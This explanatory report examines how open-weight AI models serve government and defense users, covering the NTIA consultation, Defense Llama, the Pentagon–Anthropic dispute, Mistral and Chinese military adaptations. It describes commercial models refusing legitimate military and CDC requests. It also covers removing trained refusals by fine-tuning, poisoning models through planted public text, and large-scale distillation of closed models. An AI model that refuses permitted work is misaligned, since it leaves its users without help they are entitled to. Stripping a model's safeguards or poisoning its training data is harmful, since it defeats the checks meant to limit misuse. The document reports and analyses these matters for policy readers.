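# Open-weight AI models in government and defense: usefulness and security

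## What are open-weight models, and how did governments come to use them?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone may download, usually under a license and often without its training data. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone who has them can run the model, study it and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and provides access through a service or a controlled installation. OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on closed models, while Meta's Llama models are open-weight. Governments and armed forces use both kinds. In 2024, the US government held a public consultation on open-weight models, and Meta changed its rules to let the US military use Llama. The White House endorsed open-weight models in July 2025.

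### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model answers a request by turning the text into numbers and running them through a long calculation. The weights are the fixed numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer's software adjusts the weights over many examples to improve the model's predictions. The finished weights are saved as a file. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is too much for an ordinary laptop's memory but manageable for a server. Users can shrink the model by storing each weight less precisely, a technique called quantization. At half a byte per weight, the same model takes up about 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

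Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change what it knows or does. An agency might fine-tune a general model on its own repair manuals, or on a language that the developer neglected. Fine-tuning takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the main US government study of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the study. Fine-tuning is just as easy for people who want to misuse a model. Developers give their models safeguards, which are training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning and share the altered copy.

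Many people, including Meta's executives, call open-weight models "open source", but that term implies more than downloadable weights. Open-source software comes with code that anyone can rebuild and reuse. The Open Source Initiative, which oversees the term, published a definition for AI in 2024. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, by the journalist Meyer (2024), explains that Llama doesn't meet it because Meta does not disclose the training data and restricts what people may do with the model. Openness is better thought of as a scale, and the Software & Information Industry Association's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (SIIA, 2024) uses one from researchers at Stanford. It runs from fully closed models, through several kinds of online access, to downloadable weights, and then to models released with their weights, data and code.

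The difference between open weights and open source matters in practice for governments. With only the weights, an agency can run, test and modify a model, but it cannot inspect the data the model was trained on. NTIA thought that most useful testing requires access to the weights, but that weights alone are not enough for the most exhaustive testing.

### Where the model runs

Users can run an open-weight model on their own servers or access it through the developer's, and only the first option keeps their data in-house. Suppose an analyst wants a summary of an internal report. If the agency runs a copy of the model on its own servers, the report and summary stay there, and the developer never learns of them. If the analyst instead uses the developer's website or API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), the text of the report goes to the developer's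 servers, even though the weights are free to download. The developer can then store the text, filter it or cut off the analyst's access.

Renting a cloud server falls between running a model on one's own hardware and using the developer's service. NTIA counted a model on a rented server as running on the user's own resources because the developer does not see the user's data. But the cloud company holds that data, so the setup is only as private as the company's service.

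An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or other outside networks. Requests from inside it cannot reach a developer's server, so the model must run inside the network too. The most sensitive American defense work happens on networks the Pentagon labels Impact Levels 6 and 7, which hold secret and more highly classified data. A closed model can run on such networks if its developer agrees to install it there. An agency can install an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation, provided the license permits the use, a condition that mattered in Llama's case.

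### The 2024 consultation

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to consult the public on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defined dual-use foundation models as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping to design biological weapons or enabling powerful cyberattacks. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its questions in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26 and accepted comments until March 27. NTIA counted 332 comments, though the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* put the number at 362.

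One question was how these models could support national security. SIIA, whose members include both developers and users of AI, pointed to the benefit of "models that are highly adaptable for different national security missions" and added that, according to public reporting, such work was already well under way at the Pentagon. It also thought they could help American influence abroad, because American models would spread without the vulnerabilities or biases that some other governments might require their developers to include. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, EleutherAI, a nonprofit that recommended open-source AI, argued that open models serve users who must keep their data strictly private, and gave government benefits as one example. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote that responsibly developed open models were "likely to be less susceptible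 to harms and misuse" than models that outsiders cannot audit.

NTIA's report described open models' ability to work on disconnected networks as a danger, though it later became a main selling point to American agencies. NTIA reasoned that because open models are cheap and can run where connections are poor, it would be easier for "countries of concern" to build them into military and intelligence systems.

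Several commenters emphasized the risks. OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its models. It argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the model on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that leading Chinese laboratories had used Llama's architecture and training process to build models of similar performance. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, stressed that nobody can reverse a release. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) made the most restrictive proposal, asking the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

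Some of these commenters had a commercial stake. OpenAI sells access to closed models, and Meta, which told NTIA that broad availability served the national interest, gives away open ones. NTIA also qualified OpenAI's example, noting that the hackers had chosen closed models when open ones were available.

NTIA considered marginal risk, meaning the risk that a new open model adds beyond what closed models, older technology and already published weights make possible. This test is sensible but hard to apply because it requires knowledge of models that do not exist yet. On July 30, 2024, NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but collect evidence, judge it against thresholds set in advance, and keep the option of restrictions open. An appendix gave the example of a person with a specialized master's degree who could use a language model to make a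 weapon from materials that a specialty supplier sells without restriction. In that case, it said, officials should consider restricting either that class of model or the materials.

In the fact sheet for its report, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as supporting wide availability of open models, but the report itself is more guarded. NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and acknowledged that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future releases. Commenters disagreed about how far open models trailed closed ones: the Center for AI Policy estimated a year and a half, the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, and Meta said that no general estimate was possible. The study also excluded many capable open models because they had fewer than 10 billion weights.

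NTIA acknowledged that its recommendation has a timing problem. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model was public, when a restriction could no longer recall it. Monitoring therefore protects against the next release more than the current one. It can do better only if evaluators learn to predict what open models will be able to do. NTIA's main suggestion for this was to watch the leading closed models, whose abilities it expected open models to match within months or years.

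### Meta's exception for the military

Meta let the public download Llama, but its license prohibited military applications. On November 4, 2024, the company made an exception by allowing US government agencies and the companies that support them to use Llama, including for defense and national security. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024). Meta gave Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand similar access, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*.

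Clegg named 14 partner companies. Lockheed Martin, Anduril, Leidos and Booz Allen were defense contractors. The rest were technology suppliers and consultancies: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, Palantir, Databricks, Snowflake, Scale AI, Deloitte and Accenture Federal Services. Amazon and Microsoft were to host the models on secure clouds for sensitive data, while IBM would bring them to data centers that national security agencies manage themselves.

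Most of the first uses were office and workshop tasks. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Lockheed Martin (2024) had built Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large quantities of company data on its own premises. The company reported that more than 40,000 of its US employees were already using the tool, but did not say how much better or faster their work became. Scale AI's project was closer to military operations. It was fine-tuning Llama to help plan missions and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, and *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* identifies this version as Defense Llama.

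Llama's weights were already public, so Meta was granting permission rather than access. Law-abiding contractors needed that permission, but others could use the model without it. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on an older version of Llama without asking Meta.

One reason Clegg gave was that language models could help the country directly by streamlining logistics, tracking terrorist financing and strengthening cyber defenses. His larger reason was that he expected one open AI standard to spread around the world, as the operating systems Linux and Android had, and wanted it to be American rather than Chinese.

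Critics thought Meta was acting in its own interest. Gizmodo mocked the announcement's patriotic tone and noted the departure from Meta's own use policy. Meyer suggested that Meta wanted Washington to accept its restricted version of "open source" as genuinely open source, while the ChatBIT story was prompting members of Congress to call for export controls on AI. American rules on encryption software exempt public code that has no limits on further distribution, and Meyer suspected that Meta would not want the same test applied to AI, given Llama's restrictions. Meyer did not think the announcement was a reaction to ChatBIT, because Meta could not have assembled that many partners in a couple of days.

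The commercial reading seems right, but it has little bearing on whether the models are useful to an agency, and Meta made a more detailed practical case over the following year. In September 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) announced that Meta was extending the permission to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, explained that governments could download Llama without passing sensitive data through an outside AI provider, fine-tune it on their own secret material, host it at various levels of classification and put it on devices in the field. The US Army's Combined Arms Support Command was testing Llama with augmented and virtual reality to speed up routine repairs.

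Kaplan wrote that Meta would consider adding more countries, in consultation with the US government. An ally that relies on Llama therefore depends on Meta for permission under the license and for newer versions, but it can keep running the copy it already has without Meta's help.

### The AI Action Plan

By then the argument about sensitive data had become White House policy. The *2025 AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released on July 23, 2025, has a passage headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The plan says that start-ups can use such models without depending on a closed provider, and that academic researchers often need the weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The reason most relevant to government is that many businesses and public bodies have "sensitive data that they cannot send to closed model vendors". The plan also cites the national interest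 and calls for American leadership in open models "founded on American values".

The plan also says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and research (FedScoop, 2025). Clegg had made nearly the same argument the previous November, and Meta endorsed the plan. The White House left the choice between open and closed release to developers, and gave the federal government the job of creating a "supportive environment". The law firm McDermott's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* lists three means, none aimed at defense agencies: easier access to large-scale computing for start-ups and academics, partnerships with the National AI Research Resource, and NTIA-led programs to help small and mid-sized businesses adopt open models.

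Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that the endorsement came despite worries inside the administration that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. NTIA had devoted much of its 2024 report to that kind of risk. The 2025 plan does not address the risks of relying on open weights, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted in *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America’s Path to Global AI Leadership*.

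Suppliers have since developed products in response to the government's interest. The Pentagon reached its own agreements with AI companies in May 2026, and on June 30 the software company Palantir introduced a system that lets US agencies run Nemotron, a family of open models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, on air-gapped networks. According to *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026), the agencies can train the models on their own data and will own the results, including the weights. The policy debate continued in August 2026, when an industry letter from Microsoft (2026) and others urged the United States to lead in open weights and warned against "sweeping restrictions" on the techniques developers use to build on existing models.

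## Do open-weight models serve government and defense users better than closed ones?

Suppose an intelligence unit keeps 200,000 classified reports on an air-gapped network, and its analysts want to query them in plain English. An analyst might ask which reports mention a certain port and whether those reports agree about what passes through it. A tool for this usually uses retrieval, in which search software finds the passages that seem most relevant and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer that cites them. The model does not have to be trained on the reports, but it does have to run inside the network.

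An open-weight model can do this job. So can a closed one, if its developer agrees to install it.

### Secrecy

Secrecy, once the simplest argument for open weights, is now a much weaker one in the United States because closed models also run on classified networks. American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that among the original suppliers to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, only Anthropic also had models in classified work.

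On May 1, 2026, the War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) sell mainly closed models, though each has also published some weights. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide cloud infrastructure. The open side consists of NVIDIA, with its Nemotron models, and Reflection, which DW describes as a start-up making open-source AI.

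The announcement was partly a statement of intent. Some of the companies were still finalizing details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and the Pentagon gave no dates or prices. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called open source "a new effort here at the department". It may have been new as a purchasing policy, but Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders had written two months earlier, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, that the department already ran dozens of open-weight models.

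For the intelligence unit, a closed model installed this way is about as private as an open one. According to evidence in the California case that the government did not rebut, Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and then cannot see what users type. The version for national security users records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores.

Open weights still have some smaller advantages. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to receive a Top Secret facility clearance, which the developer of an open model doesn't need, though whoever installs the model does. A unit that wants a closed model adapted must also tell the developer something about its intended use. And the May agreements serve the Pentagon, which has enormous bargaining power. A small ally or a police intelligence office may be unable to get any closed developer to install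 a model on its premises, and for such a user the original argument for open weights still holds.

### Customization

Defense Llama is the best-known case of a government supplier adapting an open model. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and sells AI tools to the government, spent about a year building it from Meta's Llama 3. Scale launched it on November 4, 2024, the same day Meta announced its exception for military users.

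Scale built Defense Llama to answer questions about warfare that commercial models refused. Dan Tadross, then Scale's head of federal delivery, said in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) that commercial models refused such questions even on secure networks with approved users. He said an officer running an exercise might be told to seek a diplomatic solution, at which point "you slam the laptop closed". Scale fine-tuned the model on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. It then adjusted the model's tone by showing it preferred answers, many based on the intelligence agencies' style guides. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) calls the model accurate but gives no test scores to support this.

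In a demonstration, Scale asked Defense Llama and another commercial model which munition a planner should choose to destroy a hardened structure near a civilian facility. Defense Llama answered at length and listed factors to consider, while the other model apologized and declined. The two models split the same way on a question about Iranian tactics. The demonstration shows that Scale had removed the refusals, but it provides little evidence that the answers were right, because the other model gave no answers to compare them with.

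Weapons experts criticized the model's answer in a similar example on Scale's website. The imagined user asks which guided bombs an F-35B could use on a reinforced concrete building while limiting collateral damage, and the model suggests three, weighing from 500 to 2,000 pounds. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, told The Intercept (2024) that the answer misidentified warheads, that the United States has no 500-pound penetrating bomb, and that nobody could give useful advice without knowing more about the building. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said a targeting cell would laugh anyone who proposed the method out of the room. Bryant and N.R. Jenzen-Jones, of the consultancy Armament Research Services, also objected to the question because it assumes that the number of civilian deaths depends mostly on the choice of bomb.

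Scale replied that the image was a hypothetical website example and did not represent what the deployed model produces. It later added the caption "for demo purposes only". The reply is a fair defense of the model, since the experts had not used it, but it leaves the public with no evidence of the model's quality. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised a $100 million contract with Scale to $500 million for help with sifting data and making decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). The increase is good evidence of demand, but not of accuracy.

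Closed developers can make similar changes, but the customer has to ask. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, released after a lawsuit, in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an earlier draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the final agreement left it out. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whichever account is correct, the Pentagon had to negotiate with OpenAI for the kind of change that Scale made to Llama on its own.

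Sometimes the negotiation is easy. When a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. The California court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome.

The intelligence unit probably needs a model that won't refuse to discuss weapons and killing, since its reports are full of both. It is less likely to need a model fine-tuned on the reports themselves. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* recommends that agencies train Nemotron on their own data, and describes the resulting weights as encoding the agency's "operational knowledge". But a model trained on secret reports may repeat them to a user who lacks clearance for them, and the unit would have to guard the weights as closely as the reports. Retrieval avoids this, because the search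 software can check each analyst's permissions before it fetches a passage. Retrieval also works equally well with a closed model. Fine-tuning is more useful for teaching a model a format, a specialist vocabulary or a neglected language.

### Control

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made control the most prominent argument for open weights. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it did not think the model was safe for either. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. Michael said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception, which he took as a demand for a role in operations.

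On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases.

In California on August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, although she noted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. A Pentagon memo had warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation, leaving the department with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Lin found that Anthropic cannot alter the model or shut it down once it is installed. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

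On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the other law, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges observed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might change Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

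Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* as open in November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

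The rulings are easier to reconcile on the technology than on the law. A developer cannot change a file on a disconnected network, so the memo was wrong to describe sabotage in mid-operation. But the developer does decide what the next version will refuse. According to S&P Global, government lawyers in California fell back on this point, arguing that Anthropic might manipulate future updates, and Lin asked why a company that raised questions should be suspected of building a kill switch. The appeals court thought the worry reasonable. A supplier's training choices affect what its customers can do, even if Anthropic would not sabotage anything. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-administration America First Policy Institute, argues more modestly that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend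 on it.

With open weights, the intelligence unit would avoid many of these problems. It could keep its copy after a dispute with the developer and fine-tune the model to remove refusals that interfered with its work. But it would still need the developer for newer versions, and it would inherit any tendencies the developer had trained into the model, including ones nobody had noticed.

Signing up more suppliers, as Michael did, is another way to avoid depending on one vendor. Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* quotes him saying that the department had been "single-threaded" on one vendor and could not easily switch, because fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work. An Oracle executive told Nextgov/FCW that the department wanted to replace Anthropic with four providers. If the unit builds its search tool so that it can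 swap models, it gets much of the independence that open weights offer. But four closed suppliers could all refuse the same thing, so it is still useful to keep a published model in reserve.

### Mistral and European sovereignty

European governments also worry that the supplier answers to a foreign government. A French commander who relies on a closed American model depends on both the company and the US government. Trump's order of February 2026 showed how quickly the US government can cut off an AI product, at least from its own agencies.

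In January 2026 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company, that gives all the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models, software and services. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement, and the systems run on infrastructure under French control.

Mistral publishes the weights of only some of its models. It released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows almost any use, including military use. It kept the weights of Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, closed, but business customers could pay to install the model on their own machines. Mistral Large 2, from 2024, had downloadable weights, but its license required a separate agreement for commercial use. An agreement covering Mistral's whole range therefore does not commit the French forces to open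 weights.

French sovereignty here seems to depend more on the supplier's nationality and the location of the servers than on openness. With a closed Mistral model, the ministry would depend on Mistral much as the Pentagon did on Anthropic, except that French law would govern any dispute. Large 3, whose weights are open, gives the ministry a fallback it would keep regardless of any contract. Both arrangements still depend on American chips.

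### Capability and cost

Open models used to be clearly worse than closed ones, but the gap has narrowed. In 2024, commenters told NTIA that open models trailed closed ones by six to 18 months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026), the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag is longer in some fields, including cybersecurity.

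The second figure is the relevant one for an American intelligence unit, which is unlikely to get permission to put Chinese weights on a secret network. Even six months may overstate what the unit would lose by using an open model, because cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new version of a closed model before approving it for classified networks. For questions about a port, a good deal also depends on whether the search software finds the right passages, regardless of the model's license. The gap would matter more if the unit wanted an AI agent to work through thousands of reports unaided and build a case from them. General benchmarks cannot settle how much the gap matters for the unit's work. The unit would learn more by testing both kinds of model on a few hundred real questions with known answers.

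Open weights are usually free to download, but running them costs money. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion weights, so at one byte per weight it needs 675 gigabytes of fast memory just to hold them. A server with eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each, can store the weights and still have memory left for processing text. Such servers sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a unit that cannot tolerate an outage needs two. A smaller model would fit on much cheaper equipment and might be good enough for summaries.

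Open and closed models need similar hardware on an air-gapped network, so the larger difference is who does the work. The developer of a closed model and its cloud partner handle much of the installation and support, while an agency using an open model must find people to install and patch the software that runs the model, maintain the search index, enforce access rules, and test every replacement. These people need security clearances as well as skills that private companies pay well for.

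An agency can also buy this help. Scale offers its defense models only inside its own platform, Donovan, and Palantir packages Nemotron with its own software. The agency then owns its weights but depends on an integrator, and leaving Palantir may be no easier than leaving OpenAI. NVIDIA argues that open models cut costs and notes that about two-thirds of companies already use them, though as a chipmaker it gains when customers run models on their own machines. Open weights are most likely to save money for a large organization that keeps its servers busy and already employs the engineers it needs. A unit with forty analysts would probably do better to share a service that its parent department runs.

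### Are commercial models fit for targeting?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, thinks there is a more serious problem than whether models are open or closed. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that neither kind should be used for military intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

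Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argued that commercial developers train on huge collections of text that include personal information about ordinary people, and that no one has a reliable way to stop that information from contributing to surveillance and targeting. Because the models are commercial, adversaries can get the same capability. Training on public data also lets attackers compromise the models by publishing material that they expect developers to collect. The researchers concluded that it may be necessary to insulate military systems, and personal data, from commercial models altogether. Restricting the release of weights would not be enough, because closed models are trained on the same kind of data.

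This criticism also applies to Defense Llama. Scale made it by fine-tuning Llama on military doctrine, and fine-tuning does not remove the original training data.

Tadross responded to general worries about the technology by saying that failing to adopt it is riskier than adopting it responsibly. That may be right about AI in general, but it does not show that a commercial language model is the right tool for choosing targets. A better reply is that people make the decisions. Bryant described targeting as the work of a team of experts who agree on a choice, and such a team would catch the errors in Scale's example. Jenzen-Jones was less reassured, because a user without that expertise "is less likely to question" wrong technical details. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomed the May agreements but said the department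 must train people to resist automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to machines.

Kahn also pointed out that much of the Pentagon's work is paperwork, such as printing background documents and filling in forms. AI Now's argument has little force there. The intelligence unit is an intermediate case. The critique covers intelligence work, and the concerns about personal data and planted text apply to the unit. But unlike an officer with minutes to approve a strike, an analyst who gets an answer about the port can check it against the cited report, and a mistake usually just wastes time.

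Building a model for military use alone, without commercial data, would meet AI Now's objection but make the model much less capable. Language models get their general competence from enormous amounts of ordinary text, and a military archive is small by comparison. Schneier and Sanders argued instead that if the public objects to AI in mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, it should pass laws against those uses rather than rely on a company's contract terms. Such a law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, whereas a supplier's usage policy does little to constrain an agency that can download the weights and retrain them.

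## Once weights are published, who else can use them and who can fix them?

A foreign army can alter published weights just as Scale AI altered Llama, and it doesn't need the developer's consent. The best-known case is ChatBIT, the intelligence tool that Chinese researchers built on Llama before Meta opened the model to the US military.

### ChatBIT

Researchers from the Beijing Institute of Technology, Minzu University of China and two institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), developed ChatBIT. They wanted a model for open-source intelligence, meaning intelligence drawn from public material, and thought that existing models made up too much to be used directly. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how they fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13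 billion weights, on about 100,000 military dialogue records collected online. They then compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other researchers had built on LLaMA.

ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. These measures, usually on a scale of 0 to 100, compare the wording of a model's answer with that of a reference answer. BLEU measures how many of the model's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both answers in the same order.

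These scores reward wording similar to a reference answer, whether or not the answer is true. If the reference is "The missile has a range of 300 kilometers" and a model writes 900 instead of 300, its answer matches seven of the eight words but would badly mislead a planner. A correct answer in different words would score poorly. Fine-tuning on military dialogues would probably raise the scores by a few points just by teaching the model to write like the references. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports a more informative example from the paper, in which ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not, although the researchers chose that example themselves.

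Press coverage made ChatBIT sound stronger than this. According to OODA Loop, it outperformed models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4. Cheung's account shows that the 90 percent figure describes Vicuna. The figure is generous even for Vicuna, because its developers claimed about 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT, which then ran on a weaker model than GPT-4, and they used GPT-4 as the judge. Zhang and colleagues' abstract does not compare ChatBIT with GPT-4.

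Reports also differ on which Llama the researchers used. The Japan Times and RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) name Llama 2. Cheung does too, but cites the February 2023 paper that introduced the first Llama. The ChatBIT paper's abstract, which is the better source, names LLaMA-13B. That suggests the first version, which was 16 months old when the ChatBIT paper appeared in June 2024.

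Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, called any use of its models by the PLA "unauthorized", according to BTW Media. Analysts disagreed about how much the case mattered. Cheung concluded that adaptations of Llama were improving China's defense capabilities, and described other projects, including one in which researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. They reported that reward scores in a simulation rose by 25 to 31 percent. *Artificial Eyes*, a 2025 study by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, found it unclear how effective such tools would be and warned that the people who build and sell them have reason to exaggerate. The evidence fits this cautious reading better, because ChatBIT's developers did not say whether anyone had put it into service, and AVIC's result came from a simulation. The case does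 prove that military researchers could obtain and adapt the model without Meta's permission.

### What the Chinese military uses now

The PLA has since turned to Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that called for DeepSeek-based tools. In a separate review published in the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters counted a dozen PLA tenders that referred to DeepSeek and one that named Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

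The notices below give an idea of the range. McFaul and Bresnick describe the two from 2025 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The others come from a November 2026 report by two House committees, which Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes.

| Date of notice | Models | What the military wanted |
|---|---|---|
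| October 2024 | GLM, from the company Zhipu | A model for an office network, adaptable for local use |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range (a practice network for hacking and defense) with "intelligent attack" |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system |
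| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Software development and AI agents on a network with no internet access |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |

Several of these requests depend on the model being able to run inside a closed military network, which also attracts American agencies. But a tender only shows what a unit wanted to buy, and the House committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick, who were both at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, acknowledge that public notices cannot support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. The platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so dozens of them do not look like wholesale adoption.

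Chinese military experts have doubts about DeepSeek's models too. Cheung and Lau cite specialists at an army academy who thought R1 was too large for small drones, and who found that the more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other evaluators complained that response times were uneven and that tests were too small to trust. Chinese police forces are trying DeepSeek in video surveillance, but mostly use it for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

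Withholding American weights would probably do little to hold back the PLA today. The strongest open model is Chinese, and the PLA also wants domestic technology for political reasons. Llama was more valuable to Chinese researchers in 2023, when they had fewer good models of their own. Withholding could become worthwhile again if an American developer built a model well ahead of anything from China, but the developer would have to recognize that lead before publishing the weights.

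McFaul and Bresnick recommend restricting chips instead. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, so they expect tighter controls to slow both China's commercial laboratories and the military units that adopt their models. They found PLA requests for restricted NVIDIA chips, including one for sixteen H100s to run research with DeepSeek and Qwen. But the effect on the military could take years to appear, and suppliers are already moving to Chinese hardware. One of the largest PLA contractors in Cheung and Lau's study builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors.

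### Closed models leak too

Others can copy much of a model's capability even if its developer keeps the weights secret. In distillation, a company asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The technique is common and often legitimate, but most providers of closed models forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, they said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly used resellers that hid where the requests came from. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

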